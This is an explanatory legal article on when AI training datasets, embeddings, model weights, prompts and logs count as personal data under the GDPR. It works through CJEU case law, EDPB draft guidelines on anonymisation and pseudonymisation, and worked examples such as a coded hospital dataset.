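# When AI Training Data, Models and Logs Count as Personal Data

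## The two questions in the legal definition of personal data

Data protection law applies to information only if it is personal data. In the European Union, the main data protection law is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which governs how companies, public bodies and other organisations collect, store, use and share information about people. AI developers encounter it at almost every stage of their work, including when they gather text and images for training, release a trained model, and store users' conversations with it.

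Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". A person is identifiable if someone can identify them directly or indirectly, for example by a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or factors specific to their physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, exclude companies and the dead, although each member state may make its own rules about dead people's data.

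The definition determines whether the GDPR's duties apply. Whoever controls personal data must have a legal ground for using it, inform the people concerned, keep the data accurate and secure, respond to requests to see or erase it, and answer to a supervisory authority. None of these duties apply to data outside the definition, which under Recital 26 includes anonymous information, even when it is used for research or statistics. Under the GDPR, a developer may therefore keep a truly anonymous dataset indefinitely and sell it to anyone. The duties for personal data vary somewhat (they are stricter for health data, for instance), but there is no intermediate category for data that might or might not identify someone.

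The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, splits the definition into two questions: whether the information relates to a natural person and, if so, whether that person is identified or identifiable. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data is anonymous if the answer to either question is no. The EDPB adopted the guidelines in July 2026 as a draft for public consultation. They do not bind the courts, but they are the best guide to how the authorities will read the law. The answers can differ between holders of the same data, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) accepted in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The wording of the definition looks fairly stable. EU governments agreed in October 2026 to defend it in negotiations over a reform package, the Digital Omnibus, despite critics' complaints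 that it covers nearly everything, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### When information relates to a person

The phrase "any information" is about as broad as it sounds. The fullest account of it is still *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007) by the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body that preceded the EDPB. The Working Party was interpreting the 1995 directive that the GDPR later replaced, but the core of the definition is the same. It concluded that information can be a fact or an opinion ("Titius is a reliable borrower"), can take the form of free text, sound, pictures or binary code, and need not be true. A claim that a chatbot has made up about a named person is therefore still information relating to that person.

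"Relating to" is harder because much information appears to be about a thing, such as a house, a car or a telephone line. The Article 29 Working Party said that information relates to a person if it has any one of three links to them.

- Content: the information is about the person, like a medical test result.
- Purpose: someone uses the information, or is likely to, in order to evaluate the person, treat them in a certain way or influence their behaviour.
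- Result, which later texts call effect: using the information is likely to affect the person's rights and interests, whether or not anyone intends it.

The value of a house can be personal data or not, depending on why someone uses it. Data protection law doesn't apply if an analyst uses the figure only to illustrate prices in a district, but the figure is personal data about the owner if a tax office uses it to work out what the owner owes. Data can also relate to a person through its effect, even if nobody is using it to assess them. The Working Party gave the example of a taxi company that tracks its cars by satellite so that it can send the nearest one to each customer. The data is about cars, but it also relates to the drivers because it would show whether they speed, take odd routes or are resting. It is enough that someone might treat a driver differently because of the data, even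 if the impact is small.

One item can therefore relate to several people. In another of the Working Party's examples, a girl draws her family during a psychiatric test in a custody case. The drawing reveals something about her state of mind and about how her parents behave, so the parents may have a right to see it. But information doesn't relate to a person merely because it appears in the same document as information about them. In the minutes of a meeting, for example, Titius's personal data includes what he said but not what Gaius said, even if Titius raised the topic. The test applies to each item separately, so applying it to a training set is laborious.

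For some years it was unclear whether the courts would accept this. In *YS and Others* (2014), the CJEU held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself the applicant's personal data. Korff (2014), a professor of international law, objected that the ruling directly contradicted the Working Party's opinion and seriously limited the reach of the whole data protection regime.

In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU came much closer to the Working Party's view. Nowak was a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed the same open-book finance exam four times. In May 2010 he asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script. The Irish Data Protection Commissioner sided with the institute and declined to investigate, under a rule for frivolous or vexatious complaints.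 The case reached the Irish Supreme Court, which asked the CJEU whether an exam script could be personal data.

The CJEU held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Nowak's exam answers were linked to him in all three ways, so they related to him. The content of such answers reflects what the candidate knows and, in some cases, how the candidate thinks. The institute's purpose in collecting them is to judge the candidate's ability, and their effect can be to decide whether the candidate enters the profession. An examiner's comments on the script are the candidate's personal data for the same reasons, and they are also the examiner's. The exam questions are not the candidate's personal data.

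The Commissioner and the Irish government had objected that if the exam script was personal data, candidates would gain a right to correct it. The CJEU did not accept this as a reason to exclude the script from the definition. A wrong answer accurately records what the candidate knew on the day, so there is nothing to correct. The judges also stressed that a script outside the definition would lose every safeguard, from the rules on lawful use to supervision by the authorities. Because these safeguards apply only to data that meets the definition, courts always have a reason to read it broadly.

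*Nowak* firmly supports the three-part test, but it was a fairly easy case because all three links were present. It gives little guidance on data that is linked to a person only by its effect, like the taxi positions. For such data, the EDPB's draft is more demanding than the 2007 opinion, at least in its wording. It requires a "concrete possibility" that processing the information will lead someone to treat the individual differently. The taxi data still passes, because it lets the company monitor performance and see when a driver takes a break. AI services produce plenty of similar data. Suppose the provider of a coding assistant logs requests per minute for each licence to plan its server capacity. If an employer could read that log to see when each programmer stopped working, then by the same reasoning the log relates to the programmers.

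The draft also makes explicit that data can relate to a person even if the link is not visible without further processing. If a technique can extract one individual's information from a set of totals, the totals may relate to that individual. So an AI developer cannot always tell whether data relates to anyone just by looking at it.

### When a person is identifiable

Information about someone is personal data only if that person is identified or identifiable, which does not require a name. According to the EDPB, identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. Whether a detail identifies someone therefore depends largely on the context. A surname too common to identify one person in a country may well identify one pupil in a classroom. Details can also identify someone in combination. If many people on a street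 wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both, the combination identifies that person to anyone watching a camera feed of the street.

In the EDPB's online example, several websites use the same advertising company. They send it only the pages each visitor viewed and a code for that visitor, with no names, email addresses or network addresses. They derive the code from the device's "fingerprint", a combination of details such as browser, operating system, screen resolution and time zone that tends to be unique to one machine. The advertising company never learns who the visitors are, but it recognises the same code from site to site, builds a profile and chooses adverts accordingly, so it has identified them in the legal sense. The Article 29 Working Party had already argued in 2007, before the GDPR, that web tracking lets a company categorise people and make decisions about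 them without asking their names. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, however, only means of identification "reasonably likely to be used" count.

### One patient table in four forms

Four terms for kinds of data recur in any discussion of this law. Record-level and aggregate describe the shape of data. Pseudonymised and anonymous describe how far it is from the data to a person. An invented clinic with 2,400 patients can illustrate all of them. Its main table begins like this:

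| Name | Born | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Okafor | 1951 | 4051 | Diabetes |
| Jan Peeters | 1983 | 4051 | Asthma |
| Lena Horvat | 1986 | 4058 | Asthma |

This is record-level data, meaning that a reader can easily tell one individual's record from another's. The EDPB uses "record" to mean all the values that the holder knows belong to the same individual, so a record can span several rows. If Okafor comes back in March and the clinic adds a row, both rows form one record.

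The clinic now replaces the names with codes and keeps the list that matches codes to names in a separate, secure system:

| Code | Born | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-7731 | 1951 | 4051 | Diabetes |
| P-2096 | 1983 | 4051 | Asthma |
| P-5518 | 1986 | 4058 | Asthma |

This is pseudonymised data. Under Article 4(5), nobody should be able to attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the holder must keep separate and protect. The data is still record-level, and it is still personal data for the clinic, which has the list. The codes also leave the other columns unchanged, so if Okafor is the only patient born in 1951 in her postcode, a neighbour who knows her age can find her row without the list.

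Next the clinic counts patients and discards the rows:

| Born | Diabetes | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1959 | 204 | 61 |
| 1960–1979 | 97 | 88 |
| 1980–1999 | 1 | 143 |

This is aggregate data, which describes groups and contains no individual records. Aggregation alone does not make it anonymous, because the 1 in the bottom row is a group containing only one person.

Finally, the clinic publishes the sentence "Among our patients, diabetes is more common in older people." This is anonymous data because no reader could trace it to a particular patient. A reader might still guess from it that an elderly acquaintance has diabetes. The EDPB addresses such guesses with the example "Green is a popular colour". Someone could infer from this statement that Connor likes green, and that inference would be personal data about Connor. The statement itself stays anonymous because the inference rests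 on the population at large, not on anything recorded about him.

### What an AI developer has to sort

A company that builds and runs a language model holds at least six kinds of material, few of which look much like the clinic's table: scraped text and images, licensed records, embeddings, weights, prompts and logs, and usage statistics. It has to decide whether each kind counts as personal data.

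Scraped datasets can be too large for anyone to read in full, and personal data can remain even after cleaning. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. Its curators had tried to clean it, in part with a tool that blurs faces by default, but the audit still found credit card and passport numbers. It also estimated that the set includes at least 136,000 images of résumés, or roughly one sample in 94,000, and that the blurring tool had missed at least 100 million images of real faces. Even the résumés alone would be enough under the EDPB's draft, which treats a whole dataset as containing personal data if it mixes personal and anonymous data and the holder does not treat the parts separately. Hong and colleagues criticise the exemptions for "publicly available" information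 in existing privacy laws, but Article 4(1) has no such exemption, so it makes no difference that the pages were public.

Licensed records, such as coded patient files from a hospital, are usually pseudonymised before the developer receives them. The hospital can identify the patients but the developer may not be able to, so whether the records are personal data in the developer's hands depends on whose ability to identify patients counts.

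Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes from text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Other models can sometimes recover the original text from these numbers, although developers, who store embeddings in databases for search, often assume that this is impossible. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained one model to guess the text from its embedding and another to improve the guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the target and revising the text, up to five times. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the two models recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capitals and spacing, and 24.5% of general instructions. For Mistral's embedding model, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%. The prompts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and stock phrasing ("What are the symptoms of...") may have made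 the health prompts easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the models recovered names or other identifying details.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method for recovering text from embeddings that does not need a new attack model for each embedding system. On emails from the Enron corpus, it recovered sensitive information at a rate above 80% for every system tested. An embedding of a sentence about a named patient is therefore probably still personal data for anyone who has the vector and can query the model that made it.

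Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and the right prompt can make them reproduce those parts, even though their weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, contain no rows or names that anyone can look up. The link to a person is then the hidden kind that the EDPB's draft describes, which only further processing reveals.

Prompts and logs are free text, and a single entry can contain information about several people. A user who asks for help with a letter about a sister's divorce gives information about both of them, just as the examiner's comments in *Nowak* were information about both the examiner and the candidate. Deleting the account number leaves the information about the user and the sister in the text.

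Usage statistics, such as the share of conversations about tax or illness, are aggregate data and look the safest of the six. Their safety depends on how small the groups are and what else the reader knows. A developer that publishes new figures every month also gives readers more to compare.

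## Which means of identification count

Under Recital 26, only means of identification "reasonably likely to be used" count, and that likelihood depends on objective factors such as cost, time and technology. Without this limit, hardly any data would be anonymous, because an investigator with unlimited time and access to everyone else's files could put a name to almost any record about a person. The EDPB, summarising the case law, says that for data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification does not need to be zero but must be insignificant in reality.

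The CJEU has never set a numerical threshold for "insignificant". The term's meaning comes mainly from four cases, which concerned IP addresses, truck identification numbers, advertising consents and a press release.

### How the Court of Justice built the test

Patrick Breyer visited public websites run by German federal institutions. Most of these sites logged every visit to protect against attacks, recording the page, any search terms, the time and the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies a device's connection to the internet). Breyer asked the German courts to stop the government from keeping his IP address after each visit. The address was dynamic, meaning his internet provider assigned a new one each time he connected. Only the provider could match it to him.

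Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU a question that had divided legal scholars. Under the absolute approach, which the German court called objective, an IP address is personal data for everyone as soon as anyone, here the internet provider, can identify the visitor. Under the relative approach, it is personal data for the provider but not for a website that could identify the visitor only with disproportionate effort.

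In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the CJEU held that an IP address can be personal data even if no single party holds all the identifying information. The German government had the log of visits to its websites, and the internet provider had the visitor's name. Combining the two had to be a means reasonably likely to be used, which it would not be if the law prohibited it or if it took so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification was insignificant in practice. German law did not let the provider give the name directly to the website operator. After a cyberattack, however, the government could go to the competent authority, which could get the name from the provider and bring a prosecution. The CJEU thought this route was enough, subject to the German court's checks, so the address was personal data for the government as operator of the websites. It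 did not ask how often anyone used the route, so a legal power that is rarely used can make every address in a log personal data.

The next case concerned Scania, a Swedish truck manufacturer. Scania let independent businesses look up repair information on its website but did not give them its vehicle identification numbers (VINs), the unique codes that manufacturers assign to vehicles. A German association of parts wholesalers sued for better access under an EU law on repair information. A court in Cologne asked the CJEU whether that law created a legal obligation, in the GDPR's sense, to disclose the VINs.

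In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania CV AB* (2023), the CJEU held that a vehicle identification number (VIN) is not personal in itself but becomes personal for anyone who reasonably has the means to link it to a specific person. Registration certificates show the VIN with the holder's name and address, so a repairer who handles them may well have such means. If the independent businesses that receive the VIN can make this link, it is personal data for them and "indirectly" for the manufacturer that supplies it, even if the manufacturer cannot identify anyone. A company that shares data it cannot trace to anyone must therefore consider whether the recipients could identify someone from it. Scania still had to supply the numbers, because the repair law gave it a legal ground for doing so.

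IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, designed a system that records whether web users consent to the use of their data. It stores each user's choices in a string of characters called the TC String. In 2022, the Belgian data protection authority decided that this string was personal data. IAB Europe appealed, and a Brussels court referred the question to the CJEU. In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the CJEU held that the string is personal data if someone can by reasonable means associate it with an identifier, such as the IP address of the user's device, and so identify the user. This applied even though IAB Europe could not see its members' data or match a string to anyone without outside help.

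According to IAB Europe's *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024), the judges relied on information that members had to provide to the association. IAB Europe denies that it could demand such data, and the CJEU left the Brussels court to check whether it could. If it could, the ruling extends *Breyer* to identification through the rules of a private scheme. In *Breyer*, the German government could obtain a name through public authorities.

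On the same day, the CJEU decided a case about a press release. In May 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, had published a release accusing a Greek scientist of fraud with a research grant. It did not name her, but it gave her sex, nationality and profession, described her as young, and mentioned the grant of around €1.1 million, the agency that paid it and a Greek university where her father worked. A German journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter. The scientist sued for damages and lost in the General Court, the EU's lower court, which reasoned that an average reader could not have identified her from the press release alone and that the journalist was a specialist with outside knowledge.

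In *OC v Commission* (2024), the CJEU set that judgment aside. Indirect identification always involves outside information, and the law sets no conditions on who does the identifying. Press releases are written for journalists in particular, so a court cannot leave journalists out of account. The CJEU then considered two groups of readers:

- People in the scientist's own field who knew her career could recognise her from the details without disproportionate effort. She did not have to prove that any of them had done so.
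- Strangers could search the funding agency's website, which described about 70 projects hosted in Greece, with details such as the project manager, the host institution and the amount. Browsing 70 descriptions and running some further searches was not disproportionate either, particularly as a story about fraud makes readers want to investigate.

The journalist had identified the scientist, but the judges still had to ask whether the means were reasonable. The case fell under the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the CJEU reads that regulation's definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's. The case went back to the General Court, which in October 2025 ordered the Commission to pay the scientist €50,000 (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment*, 2025). The award also covered breaches of the presumption of innocence and of OLAF's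 duty to act diligently.

### Personal for everyone, or only for some

Lawyers have disagreed about which approach these rulings support. IAB Europe reads the ruling in its own case as supporting the relative approach, since the answer depended on what the association could obtain. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU considers whether Vehicle Identification Numbers constitute "Personal Data"*, observed that the judges in the Scania case avoided a clear choice. A post on the European Law Blog (2024) argued that the judgments of March 2024 limit the relative approach without ruling it out, which seems about right. The CJEU asks whether a particular holder could identify the person, as it confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* in 2025, but it takes into account all the help that holder could reasonably get. When someone publishes the data, every reader becomes a holder.

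One argument for the absolute approach is that Recital 26 refers to identification by the controller "or by another person". Another is that data moves between holders, and the people it describes cannot know who has a copy or what else that holder has. If the law protects data wherever it goes, nobody needs to investigate each holder's resources, and a company's mistake about another company's resources does not remove anyone's rights.

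But the absolute approach gives the words "reasonably likely" little effect. Breyer's provider could always identify him, so his IP address would be personal data even for a holder with no way to get the provider's records. That holder would have duties it could hardly perform, such as finding a person's data on request without knowing which data is theirs. The essay *Context Is Not a Loophole* argues that if companies gain no legal benefit from making data anonymous in a particular setting, they will keep processing it in personal form. The incentive is real, but it works only if companies correctly judge whether people can be identified in that setting, and a company that wants to escape the GDPR has a reason to underestimate others' ability to identify them.

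### The factors in the EDPB's draft guidelines

The EDPB adopted the draft guidelines on 7 July 2026 and held a consultation on them until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The EDPB often takes many months to finalise guidelines after a consultation, so the July wording may still change. Organisations that judged a dataset anonymous under the previous guidance (2014) do not have to repeat the assessment, although the EDPB considers periodic checks good practice.

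Under the draft, which follows the CJEU, a means of identification is not reasonable if it is impossible to use, takes disproportionate effort or is prohibited by law. This test concerns only possible future identification. If the holder already knows whom the data is about, the data is not anonymous. Otherwise, the EDPB wants the holder to consider all objective factors, and it lists five groups of them.

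- The data itself: whether it is aggregated, how unique the records are, and how accurate and precise the values are. An exact date of birth is more revealing than a year.
- The context: who can get at the data, and whether any limits on access are effective and permanent. A file on a public website and the same file in a locked-down system can get different answers.
- Additional information that would reveal who the people are, and how likely the holder is to obtain it. If the law provides a way to get it, as in *Breyer*, the EDPB treats that way as reasonably likely to be used.
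- The money and time the holder would need to obtain that information.
- The technology available at the time, together with developments that are reasonably foreseeable.

The cost and time needed to trace data to a person used to be the main argument that hard-to-trace data was not personal, but that argument is now weak. According to the EDPB, most documented re-identification techniques run on ordinary hardware in a reasonable time, at a cost that would not usually stop anyone. The main expense is finding and combining scattered information, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce that too, at least for public sources. For example, an agent could read the 70 project descriptions in the OC case in minutes.

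The longer a holder keeps data, the further ahead it must look for ways people could be identified. The Article 29 Working Party advised in its 2007 opinion that an organisation planning to keep data for ten years should consider what might be possible in the ninth. Nobody can predict with much confidence what AI-assisted searching will make possible by then. If a developer archives a dataset for a decade, the fact that tracing anyone in it would take too long today is a weak argument that the data is not personal.

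The holder must also count what it could do through others. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company wants to share data with a business partner and finds a technique that would re-identify people. The partner lacks the skill to use it but could easily hire someone who has it, so the technique counts as one of the partner's own means. The EDPB calls this a chain of means, and the holder must judge how likely the whole chain is to be carried out. The Scania ruling fits the same pattern, with the manufacturer as the first link and the repairers as the second.

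Almost anyone can help identify a person from data. The EDPB mentions rogue employees, partners and neighbours, investigative journalists, police and intelligence agencies, unethical companies and cybercriminals, but it does not expect every assessment to cover them all. An assessment can leave out someone who has no realistic way of getting the data and no meaningful connection to anyone who does. However, different people may each hold part of the information needed to identify someone. For example, a patient's sister may know the date of an operation but have no access to the hospital's file, while a data broker has the file but doesn't know the date.

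### Legal bans, contracts and the passage of time

A legal prohibition counts because most people and organisations obey the law. The EDPB accepts this as a starting assumption but points out that the law did in fact restrain the parties in the CJEU's cases. The assumption no longer holds if there is enough evidence of a concrete risk that someone will break the ban. The evidence could be that nobody enforces the ban, that someone would benefit from breaking it, that the relevant data is poorly protected, or that others have ignored the ban in similar situations.

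Whether one dataset is anonymous can depend on how well someone guards a different one, as an example from the EDPB shows. A media company wants to share data with a local public authority. Nobody can tell whom the data is about without privileged information on the company's servers. Breaking into these servers is illegal and the authority obeys the law, so the data is anonymous for the authority. But the company's security is becoming outdated, and hackers have broken into media companies before. Some of the people who might intercept the shared data are outside the reach of EU law, and they could probably steal the privileged information too, so the data is not anonymous for them. The company decides to upgrade its security and then run the test again.

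A contractual ban on re-identification carries less weight than a legal one. Dataset licences often include such a ban, but the EDPB does not treat it as a prohibition by law, even if it binds both parties, because they can revise or disregard it. A clause can support technical safeguards if it is reliable, verifiable and enforceable. The licence of a freely downloadable dataset seems unlikely to meet these conditions, since the publisher does not know who has a copy. Private rules seem to carry more weight when they help identification than when they forbid it. In IAB Europe's case, the CJEU assumed that members had to supply information to the association, and this was enough for the court to treat that information as within the association's reach.

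Anonymous data may also become identifiable later, as techniques improve and other datasets leak or appear online. In the EDPB's view, once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, the data is personal again and the controller is accountable for any processing of it. A security breach can have this effect immediately if the assessment relied on keeping other information secret. A company can delete its own copy, but it cannot recall a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded, so publishers have particular reason to leave a wide margin of safety when they first assess the risk.

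### Whether motivation matters

The UK kept the GDPR's basic test when it left the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the test in its 2025 guidance on anonymisation by asking whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. This imaginary person starts with no prior knowledge but is reasonably competent and wants to succeed. The intruder uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. The ICO does not assume that the intruder has specialist skills such as hacking, or commits crimes to get information.

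The EDPB, by contrast, cautions against using "lack of motivation" as a factor. Motives are hard to assess objectively and can change, and people do not always act in line with them. Identification can also happen through accident or negligence, or because outside circumstances force a holder to identify someone.

The ICO and the EDPB largely agree on motivation. The ICO assumes that somebody wants to identify the person, so a company cannot argue that nobody would bother, and the EDPB tells companies not to rely on that argument. The EDPB does still consider the risks that the re-identifier would run and the value of the re-identified data, which need not be monetary, to the extent that this value offsets the cost and effort of re-identification. In the OC case, the CJEU similarly considered how much interest a press release about fraud would arouse. A strong motive therefore makes identification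 more likely, while a weak one still helps the holder a little if identification takes a lot of money or effort. As the required cost and effort fall, less value is needed to justify them, and even idle curiosity becomes enough.

The ICO and EDPB tests differ in what the person trying to identify someone is assumed to know and be willing to do. The ICO's motivated intruder is a law-abiding outsider. The EDPB's list includes neighbours and colleagues with inside knowledge, as well as criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. OC's case would probably have the same result under either test, because a stranger could find her through the funding agency's website. Without that website, only her colleagues might have recognised her. They would have needed no effort or motive, so a test based on an outsider who goes looking could miss them. The difference is smaller in practice, because the ICO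 treats the intruder as a starting point and also expects organisations to consider people with prior knowledge. Still, a developer that releases the same data in the UK and the EU should not assume that passing the intruder test is enough for the EDPB.

### Two ways to run the assessment

Assessing every possible holder, with all its contacts and resources, is a lot of work. The EDPB offers two procedures. In the contextual procedure, the organisation identifies everyone who might get the data and assesses what each could do with it. In the simplified procedure, the organisation ignores differences in their access, additional information and other resources, and asks whether re-identification is possible at all.

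Each procedure can lead to a different error. An organisation that uses the contextual procedure may wrongly conclude that data is anonymous because it doesn't know about something that one of the holders has. The EDPB calls this a false positive, a "positive" being a finding of anonymity. It harms the people in the data, who lose their legal protection while someone can still identify them. An organisation that uses the simplified procedure may treat anonymous data as personal, which is a false negative. This harms the organisation itself, because it takes on duties it did not owe and gives up uses of the data that were allowed.

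The EDPB illustrates the contextual procedure with a research institute that holds a table of patients and has deleted the original records. Anyone who knew a patient's sex, year of birth and rough postcode, and also knew that the patient was in the table, could link the table to that person. The institute has strong security but assumes that the table might leak anyway. It lists its own staff, accidental recipients, hackers, public authorities and anyone they might pass the table to. It then decides that a patient's friends and family are extremely unlikely to receive a leaked copy, and that nobody on its list would know who was in the table. The reasoning is careful, but the conclusion depends on a prediction about where leaked data ends up, and a wrong prediction would produce the error that the EDPB warns about. The EDPB recommends safety margins for this reason.

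An organisation can also combine the two procedures, starting with the simplified one and stopping if re-identification isn't possible even in theory. If it finds a method that could work, such as combining the data with certain medical information, it can switch to the contextual procedure and ask whether any likely holder could get that information. The simplified procedure is not a stricter legal standard, and a complainant cannot prove that a company is processing personal data by showing that the data fails it. Proving that requires evidence that identification is reasonably likely from the perspective of a legally relevant holder.

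## Pseudonymised training data that one party can identify and another cannot

An AI developer may license coded records that only the supplier can trace to people. Whether those records are personal data for the developer depends on how well the supplier coded them, what else the developer knows, and whose ability to identify people is legally relevant.

### Turning names into codes

A pseudonym is a new identifier that replaces a name, phone number or patient number. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) describe two common ways to produce one.

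The simpler way is a lookup table. For each new identifier, the software generates a unique random code and adds a row that pairs the two. The code has no mathematical connection to the identifier, so nobody can recover the identifier from the code without the table. But the table needs at least one row for every person in the data. It is itself personal data, and the supplier has to keep it secret.

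The other way is to compute the code from the identifier with a cryptographic function. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and running the function backwards is practically impossible. However, an attacker can recover a hashed phone number without running the function backwards.

Suppose mobile numbers in some country consist of a fixed prefix followed by nine digits, which gives one billion possible numbers. The attacker hashes all of them and checks which hashes appear in the dataset. An ordinary computer can compute ten million hashes a second, so hashing every number takes 100 seconds. The attacker can use the same list of hashes for every record, so identifying a million people takes barely longer than identifying one.

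The remedy is to mix in a secret key, so that the supplier computes

code = H(key, phone number)

where H is a keyed one-way function. An attacker without the key can still list every phone number but cannot compute the matching codes. The key has to be hard to guess. The EDPB gives the date on which the supplier ran the process as an example of a poor key, and a random string of 20 letters and digits as a good one. Ten years contain only about 3,650 dates. An attacker who knows that a friend's number is in the dataset can hash it with each date in turn until one of the results appears there, which reveals the key. By contrast, there are 62²⁰, or about 7 × 10³⁵, strings of 20 characters if capitals and small letters both count. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 22 quadrillion years.

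Anyone who has the key can hash the billion phone numbers and rebuild the lookup table, so the supplier has to store the key away from the people who work with the coded data. The EDPB suggests keeping keys in dedicated hardware, limiting how fast the system computes codes, and logging each use.

Organisations can also divide the keys between them. Several hospitals that want to pool records about the same patients can agree on a common key and use it to compute a first code for each patient. They send these codes to a trusted service, which applies its own key to produce the final codes. The service never learns the patients' names, and no hospital can compute the final codes alone.

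### What Article 4(5) requires

Article 4(5) of the GDPR requires more than codes and a separate, protected key. According to the EDPB, the controller has to look at the whole record, because other details, such as Okafor's birth year and postcode in the clinic's table, can identify a patient. The controller would have to remove such details, make them less precise, or restrict access to a few people who cannot match the data to anyone.

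The controller also decides who must be unable to identify people from the coded data. The EDPB calls this group, together with its computers and surroundings, the pseudonymisation domain. It can be one team inside a hospital, a single outside recipient, or everyone who might try to break in. A narrow domain lets the hospital leave more detail in the data, but only if it can keep the data inside the domain and the identifying information outside it.

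The risk of identification also depends on how long a patient keeps the same code. If each patient has one code for life, a developer can follow an illness over ten years, but each new entry adds details that might help someone recognise the patient. Using a new code for every visit prevents anyone from linking the visits by code. The EDPB prefers this where the purpose allows it, and advises suppliers to omit codes unless the recipient needs them to match later deliveries or return results.

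Destroying the key does not by itself make the data anonymous, since the remaining details may still identify someone. The EDPB's guidelines, published for consultation in January 2025, are less clear about a recipient who never had the key. They rely on the words "or by another person" in Recital 26, which on their own suggest that the supplier's key makes the data personal for everyone. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the guidelines as still in processing after the consultation closed. In September 2025, the CJEU ruled on whether the supplier's key makes the data personal for a recipient who does not have it.

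### The bank shareholders' comments

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took over the rescue of Banco Popular Español. It wrote down or converted the bank's capital instruments and sold the bank. It then had to decide whether the former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation, so it asked the auditing firm Deloitte to estimate what they would have received in normal insolvency proceedings. Before deciding, the SRB invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment.

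In the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025), the SRB had kept people's identities separate from their comments fairly carefully. People first registered with proof of identity and proof that they had owned the bank's shares or debt, which a few SRB employees checked. People who qualified then received a personal link to a form with seven questions, and the system gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The employees who read the comments could see neither the registration data nor the key linking it to the codes.

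The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people through the form. It removed duplicates, sorted the rest by relevance and theme, and in June 2019 gave Deloitte access to the 1,104 comments that concerned Deloitte's valuation. The comments were stored on a secure server that only certain Deloitte staff could access. The codes allowed the SRB to prove later that someone had considered each comment. Only the SRB could link the comments to the people who wrote them, because Deloitte had no access to the registration database.

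Five complaints followed because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned that Deloitte might receive the comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform people about the recipients of their data. The SRB replied that Deloitte had not received personal data. After a review, the EDPS adopted a revised decision in November 2020, and the SRB challenged it in court.

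In *SRB v EDPS* (2023), the General Court ruled for the SRB. It faulted the EDPS for not examining whether the comments related to their authors by content, purpose or effect, and for not asking whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The EDPS appealed with the EDPB's support, while the European Commission supported the SRB.

The CJEU decided three points, set out in its press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025).

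- **Whether the comments related to their authors.** Everyone agreed that they expressed personal opinions. An opinion is an expression of someone's thinking and so is necessarily closely linked to that person. The EDPS did not need to examine content, purpose and effect.
- **Whether pseudonymised data is always personal.** It is not. Depending on the circumstances, pseudonymisation can prevent everyone except the controller from identifying the people, and the data is then not personal for those others. On this point the General Court had been right.
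- **Whose perspective counts for the duty to inform.** The duty belongs to the relationship between the controller and the person whose data it collects. Identifiability is therefore judged from the controller's side at the time of collection. The SRB had to name Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

The first holding makes it harder for developers to show that training data is not personal data. Product reviews, forum posts and survey answers are full of opinions, and each opinion relates to its author without further analysis. Such text therefore falls outside the definition only if its author is not identifiable.

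Taken together, the second and third points mean that the SRB lost the dispute even though the CJEU accepted its principle. The CJEU did not need to decide whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte, so it did not apply its most quoted holding to the facts. It set aside the 2023 judgment and sent the case back to the General Court, which is bound by these answers. The SRB can therefore no longer succeed there by showing that Deloitte could not identify who wrote the comments. The UK's Court of Appeal relied on the ruling in February 2026, and the EDPB based its draft anonymisation guidelines on it in July.

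### A hospital's coded records at an AI developer

Suppose a hospital sends an AI developer 60,000 discharge records to train a system that predicts which patients will need to return. The hospital has replaced patient numbers with keyed hashes and birth dates with birth years, and it keeps the key on a separate server.

The records are personal data for the hospital because it can identify the patients. The EDPB says in its draft guidelines that making data anonymous for the recipient does not remove any of the sender's duties. The hospital still needs a legal ground to prepare and share the records, which pseudonymising them does not provide, and it must tell patients about the developer, as *EDPS v SRB* requires.

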